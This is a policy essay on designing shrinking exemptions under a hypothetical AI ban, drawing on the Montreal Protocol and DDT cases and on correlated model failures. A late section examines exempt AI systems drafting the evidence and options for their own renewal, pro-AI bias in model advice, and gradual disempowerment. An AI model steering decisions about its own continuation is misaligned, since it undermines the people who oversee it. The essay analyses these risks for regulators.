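Under the 1992 test, a use qualifies if society needs it and nothing could replace it. Users must limit their emissions, but a use can qualify however dangerous it is. A similar test for AI would favour missile defence and power grids, where a failure could do enormous damage. The Pentagon's exemptions for mission-critical uses of Claude followed this pattern.

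Governments could instead base exemptions on how dangerous the AI is, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would. But no armed forces have negotiated over that draft, and the EU's AI Act, which governments did negotiate, excludes military AI completely.

Exemptions without a cap can last long after the reason for them has gone. The parties to the Montreal Protocol left quarantine and pre-shipment use of methyl bromide out of the controls in 1992 because they thought it had no alternatives, according to UNEP's *Methyl bromide*. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) reports that this use then stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than 20 years before recently declining.

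Feedstocks are a worse case. These are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, and the protocol does not restrict them. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that feedstocks were excluded on the assumption that production would decline and only 0.5 per cent would escape. Instead, feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, according to Eos' *Repairing the Ozone Layer May Take Longer Than Expected*. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would have been at the 2000 level of use and the assumed leak rate (2.63 × 3.6 / 0.5). If these emissions continue, the ozone layer could take 6 to 11 years longer to recover.

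In 1992 the parties also changed the definition of a controlled substance to exclude "insignificant quantities" that escape from unreacted feedstock (Ferris, 2026).

Part of the increase in feedstock emissions comes from making the gases that replaced CFCs. Similarly, if governments let developers use general models to write the conventional software that replaces AI, this exempt use would grow as the withdrawal went ahead. A hospital with permission to use AI for diagnosis could also extend it to billing at almost no cost.

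DDT is the main evidence against this prediction, because its use fell steeply without a cap. But health ministries had their own reasons to give it up, such as mosquitoes' resistance to it. The use of AI under an uncapped exemption could also fall if its users had comparable reasons to give it up.

### What exempt users would keep running

Exempt users would need data centres, engineers and copies of the models, and a government could use these to bring AI back. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty has this weakness. It lets AI chips continue to exist, so a country that broke the agreement might develop superintelligence quickly. If governments decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

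Exemptions can also make a withdrawal easier to reverse. KwaZulu-Natal could return to DDT in 2000 because factories abroad still made it, and a government that had withdrawn AI by mistake would want the same option. How quickly it could act would depend on what the exempt users had kept. A hospital needs far fewer computers to run a finished model than a developer needs to train a new one, so exemptions are more likely to help restore old services than to help resume development.

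Leaded aviation fuel suggests that a minority of users with demanding needs can keep a shared system in use. If armed forces needed the strongest general model, a developer would keep it running for them. Hospitals that could manage with a narrow model might then ask to stay on the general one, because the armed forces would be paying for most of it.

The comparison is imperfect because an airport with one tank sells the same fuel to everyone, whereas an AI developer can close accounts one by one. The developer could therefore keep the system running for users with demanding needs while withdrawing it from everyone else. But it might withdraw altogether if it lost most of its customers, as the Chemical Industries Association fears PFAS manufacturers will.

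Users may also keep AI they no longer use, just as most countries on the DDT register have kept a permission they no longer need. An unused permission does little harm, but a stored model could be stolen, and unlike Mauritius's old DDT powder it does not weaken with age. It may become less useful, though, as the software around it changes and staff forget how to work with it. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that even a retired system can keep affecting how people behave and make decisions, so deleting the model would not remove all its influence.

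### End dates for the exemption and for the ban

Drug companies developed CFC-free inhalers because they expected the exemption to end and the ban on CFCs to stay. A ban on AI, however, might be temporary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that an agreement to limit AI training last five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. Finke warns that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the time preparing to resume.

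Exempt users would probably reason the same way. A hospital that expected the ban to end in five years would have little reason to pay for a substitute when it could ask for an extension and wait. An end date should therefore speed up substitutes only if users expect the ban to outlast the exemption.

### Whether fewer deployments mean less harm

If a country cuts its CFC emissions by 90 per cent, it does roughly 90 per cent less damage to the ozone layer, but the effect of cutting AI use depends on how failures are related.

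Suppose organisations run 1,000 AI deployments and a ban leaves 100 in use. If each deployment independently has a probability *p* of a serious failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure among *n* deployments is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probabilities in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one failure, 1,000 deployments | Same, 100 deployments |
|---|---|---|
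| Independent failures, 1% each | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| Independent failures, 0.01% each | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| One flaw in every copy, with a 1% chance that all fail together | 1% | 1% |
| Independent failures of 0.01% each, plus the shared flaw | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 100 critical uses at 0.1% each and 900 others at 0.001%; the ban removes the others | 10.3% | 9.5% |

In the first row, the expected number of failures falls from ten to one. If the harm from each failure adds up, as when a chatbot gives patients bad advice, the ban prevents 90 per cent of it, as with CFCs. But if one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the ban still leaves a 63 per cent chance of one, which is far too high. When failures are rare, as in the second row, the same ban removes most of the danger.

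If the systems share a flaw, the ban does not change the chance of failure, but it reduces the number of systems that fail from 1,000 to 100. That reduction helps less if those 100 include the hospitals and power grids. The fourth row shows that a shared flaw also keeps the chance of failure above 1 per cent as long as any deployment remains.

The last row combines the arithmetic with the prediction that governments will exempt critical uses no matter how hazardous they are. If the exempt uses are the most likely to fail, a government could remove nine-tenths of all deployments and barely reduce the danger.

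These assumptions suit different hazards. Mistakes in installation, such as connecting a model to the wrong patient records, are mostly local, so treating them as independent is a fair approximation. A faulty update, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or an unwanted goal that the model acquired in training can affect every copy at once. The risk of theft depends on how many places hold the model's weights, since a thief needs to succeed at only one of them.

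The risk of deliberate misuse depends on who has access. A hundred hospitals are much less likely to design a weapon than a hundred anonymous customers, so a ban that exempted only users like hospitals could reduce that risk by more than 90 per cent. It would not work if anyone could still download a comparable model.

### How often models fail together

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites a formal analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a model's errors are perfectly correlated across the institutions that use it. In practice, the correlation should be weaker because organisations give a model different instructions and data.

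Using several models helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' answers correlate more with each other than with the truth, especially if the models are large or come from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Letting five programs vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with five independent ones.

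The risk that critical users' AI systems fail together may depend more on how capable the models are than on who supplies them. In a study of AI agents in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. If this also holds outside finance, which the study leaves open, critical users who all chose the best available models would tend to fail together whichever companies they bought from.

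Measurements of this kind depend heavily on what researchers mean by independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the apparent excess of agreement can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. Models may all fail on a question because it is hard rather than because they share a flaw. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that relying on a single algorithm is less of a problem than critics suppose. But it mainly considers decisions about individuals, such as hiring and lending, where a shared error would not cut off a region's electricity.

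A regulator can be cautious without settling this dispute. Copies of the same model certainly share any flaws it has, so the number of exempt users is a poor measure of the remaining danger.

### One model for exempt and banned uses

A general model that a hospital uses to summarise notes can also write advertisements or computer viruses. Allowing the hospital to use it for one purpose therefore gives staff a tool for banned ones too. Regulators would have to check what staff ask the model to do, probably by keeping records of their requests, which would give hospitals good reason to worry about patients' privacy. A narrow model avoids most of this problem because it can do little besides the exempt task.

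The controls that worked for CFCs would be weaker for AI. A cap on tonnage limits use because someone has to make and ship every tonne, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. UNEP's text of the 1992 decision also permits new production only if existing stocks cannot supply enough. Trained models don't get used up, so if regulators treated training as production, this condition would rule out most new models, and exempt users would have to keep the ones they had. That might suit a hospital, but an army would object if its rivals were still training better models.

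Substitutes for AI could improve much faster than substitutes for chemicals. A new inhaler typically took ten years to reach doctors. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall 27-fold during a three-year exemption. A narrow model that was too expensive to develop at the start might be affordable well before the end, so the Montreal Protocol's practice of reviewing exemptions every two years would be too slow.

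The same progress also makes a given amount of computing power more hazardous each year, whereas a tonne of CFCs does the same damage in any year. Regulators would have to keep lowering a cap on computing power to stop developers from training more capable models. A ban that restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would slow this progress but might also slow the development of narrow substitutes.

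### Whether exempt systems could influence their own renewal

AI might play a part in assessing its own exemption, because officials could use an exempt system to gather the evidence for renewal, draft the application or judge it. Chemical companies lobby to keep their exemptions, but the chemicals themselves play no part in the assessment.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people for work, taxes and military service. As AI comes to supply these instead, people could lose influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. Politicians might still formally make the decisions but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

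In an ordinary decision about an exemption, a ministry could ask its AI system to compare keeping AI with going back to human analysts. The system would draft a paper with three options, and an official would choose one. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares language models to the secretaries who drafted decisions for China's Ming emperors to approve, and argues that whoever writes the draft determines which options the ruler considers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that institutions will treat human judgement as a costly bottleneck and cut it. If they do, the ministry may have nobody left who could write a competing paper.

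There is some evidence that the advice would favour AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports that models asked for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups included AI in most of their lists of recommendations, usually in first place. The paper's salary experiment is more convincing, because those recommendations could simply have been good advice. Changing only a job's title, from an ordinary one to a matching AI one, raised the models' salary estimates by about 10 per cent. Neither experiment tested advice about regulation, so applying the results to renewal decisions is an inference.

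Officials already use language models in their work. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looks for traces of AI writing in published government documents and finds that, in China, those traces are concentrated relatively close to policy work. It also cites an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues in which exposure to language models changed civilians' policy preferences.

Critics think the theory of gradual disempowerment leaves out people's ability to respond. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that its convincing versions depend either on AI that does not do what people want or on a few people gaining power over the rest. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would hear that they were losing control and could act. Davidson also expects a gradual problem to become easier to understand as it develops, so people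 could deal with it then. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and finds it historically implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

Both objections would be stronger after a partial withdrawal. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI spreading through the economy, culture and the state at once, and a ban would remove it from much of each. A society that had agreed to such a ban would also have shown it could resist AI's spread.

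The remaining risk would be concentrated in exempt agencies, particularly military and intelligence ones, whose work outsiders seldom see. People can respond to a gradual problem only if they notice it, and secrecy makes that harder. Davidson is right that a well-aligned system's advice would be worth having, and such a system might be correct to recommend renewing the exemption. But a biased system could make the same recommendation, and a regulator would need other evidence to tell the two apart.

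Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it. An exemption reduces that sacrifice, which may help the wider ban survive. It also leaves the AI industry with customers and income, and so with the means to lobby for more exemptions.

### What an exemption would need in order to shrink

The following design is an inference from the chemical cases and from the ways AI differs from them. No government has tried it.

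Each permission should name a task, not an organisation or a model, much as regulators phased out CFC inhalers one drug at a time. A hospital would apply separately to use AI for reading scans and for summarising notes, and it would lose each permission once a substitute was good enough. Permission could also depend on circumstances. *Approaches to Structuring a High Ambient Temperature Exemption* (Seidel, Huang and Andersen, 2016) examined a time-limited exemption for air conditioning in very hot countries, where substitutes were less certain to work well. Similarly, a rural clinic without a specialist might qualify to use AI when a city hospital did not.

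The exemption would need a cap, but limiting the number of users would do little to limit how much they used AI, and a fixed limit on computing power would allow more work as algorithms improved. Regulators could instead cap the amount of work, such as the number of scans a hospital may process with AI, and separately limit how capable the model may be. They would also have to count AI supplied by outsiders, which New Orleans's rules on facial recognition did not cover.

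Permissions should expire unless the user proves they still need the system. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends clauses that automatically end emergency AI systems, along with independent boards that can revoke permission earlier. The user and the regulator should agree in advance what counts as failure. *GreenZ* (2026), a guide to designing digital services, gives the example of an AI tool that suggests how urgently patients need care. If staff overrule it more than 30 per cent of the time after a 90-day pilot, the clinic reviews whether to remove or replace it. The designers write this threshold down before launch, because people find it harder to give up a tool once they have adopted it.

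Finke notes that a fixed expiry date also gives interested parties an occasion to press for renewal. Regulators could set different dates for different tasks so that developers could not concentrate their lobbying on a single decision, though this would mean more work for the regulators.

Regulators should assess the danger of each exempt use separately from the need for it. Fewer deployments do not make a shared flaw less likely to cause a failure, so regulators would have to limit the damage each exempt system could do. They could require users to run the system on isolated computers, keep a manual way to take over, and use the narrowest model that can do the job. If one failure would still be intolerable, regulators should refuse the exemption, even for a critical use. Governments would find this rule the hardest to accept, because it could deny AI to the users who need it most.

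People who neither sell nor use the exempt system should assess renewals, without its help and with evidence from other sources. Users could provide some of that evidence by working without AI for a few weeks each year, in a simulation where doing so for real would be unsafe, and reporting what happened. This would show whether they needed the system and keep them in practice.

If no one funds substitutes, a hospital may keep AI simply because it cannot afford to hire radiologists. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) argues that before developers build a system, they should justify using AI at all and plan how to stop using it. A regulator could require such a plan, with a budget, in every exemption application. Governments would probably have to help public services that could not afford substitutes.

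When the last exemption for a model ends, regulators also have to decide what happens to its weights. If they order every user to delete them, nobody can restore the service quickly should a substitute fail, as pyrethroids did in KwaZulu-Natal. If users keep their copies, the withdrawal is easy to undo and thieves have many copies to target. A regulator could hold one secured copy and require users to delete theirs. The service could then still be restored, but the remaining copy would be an obvious target for theft, and governments would have to agree on who could release it.

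Even these rules might not shrink exemptions for cyber defence or the armed forces, because how much AI they need depends partly on what AI attackers and rival states have. Governments would have to reduce those exemptions together, and each would want to check that the others had done so.
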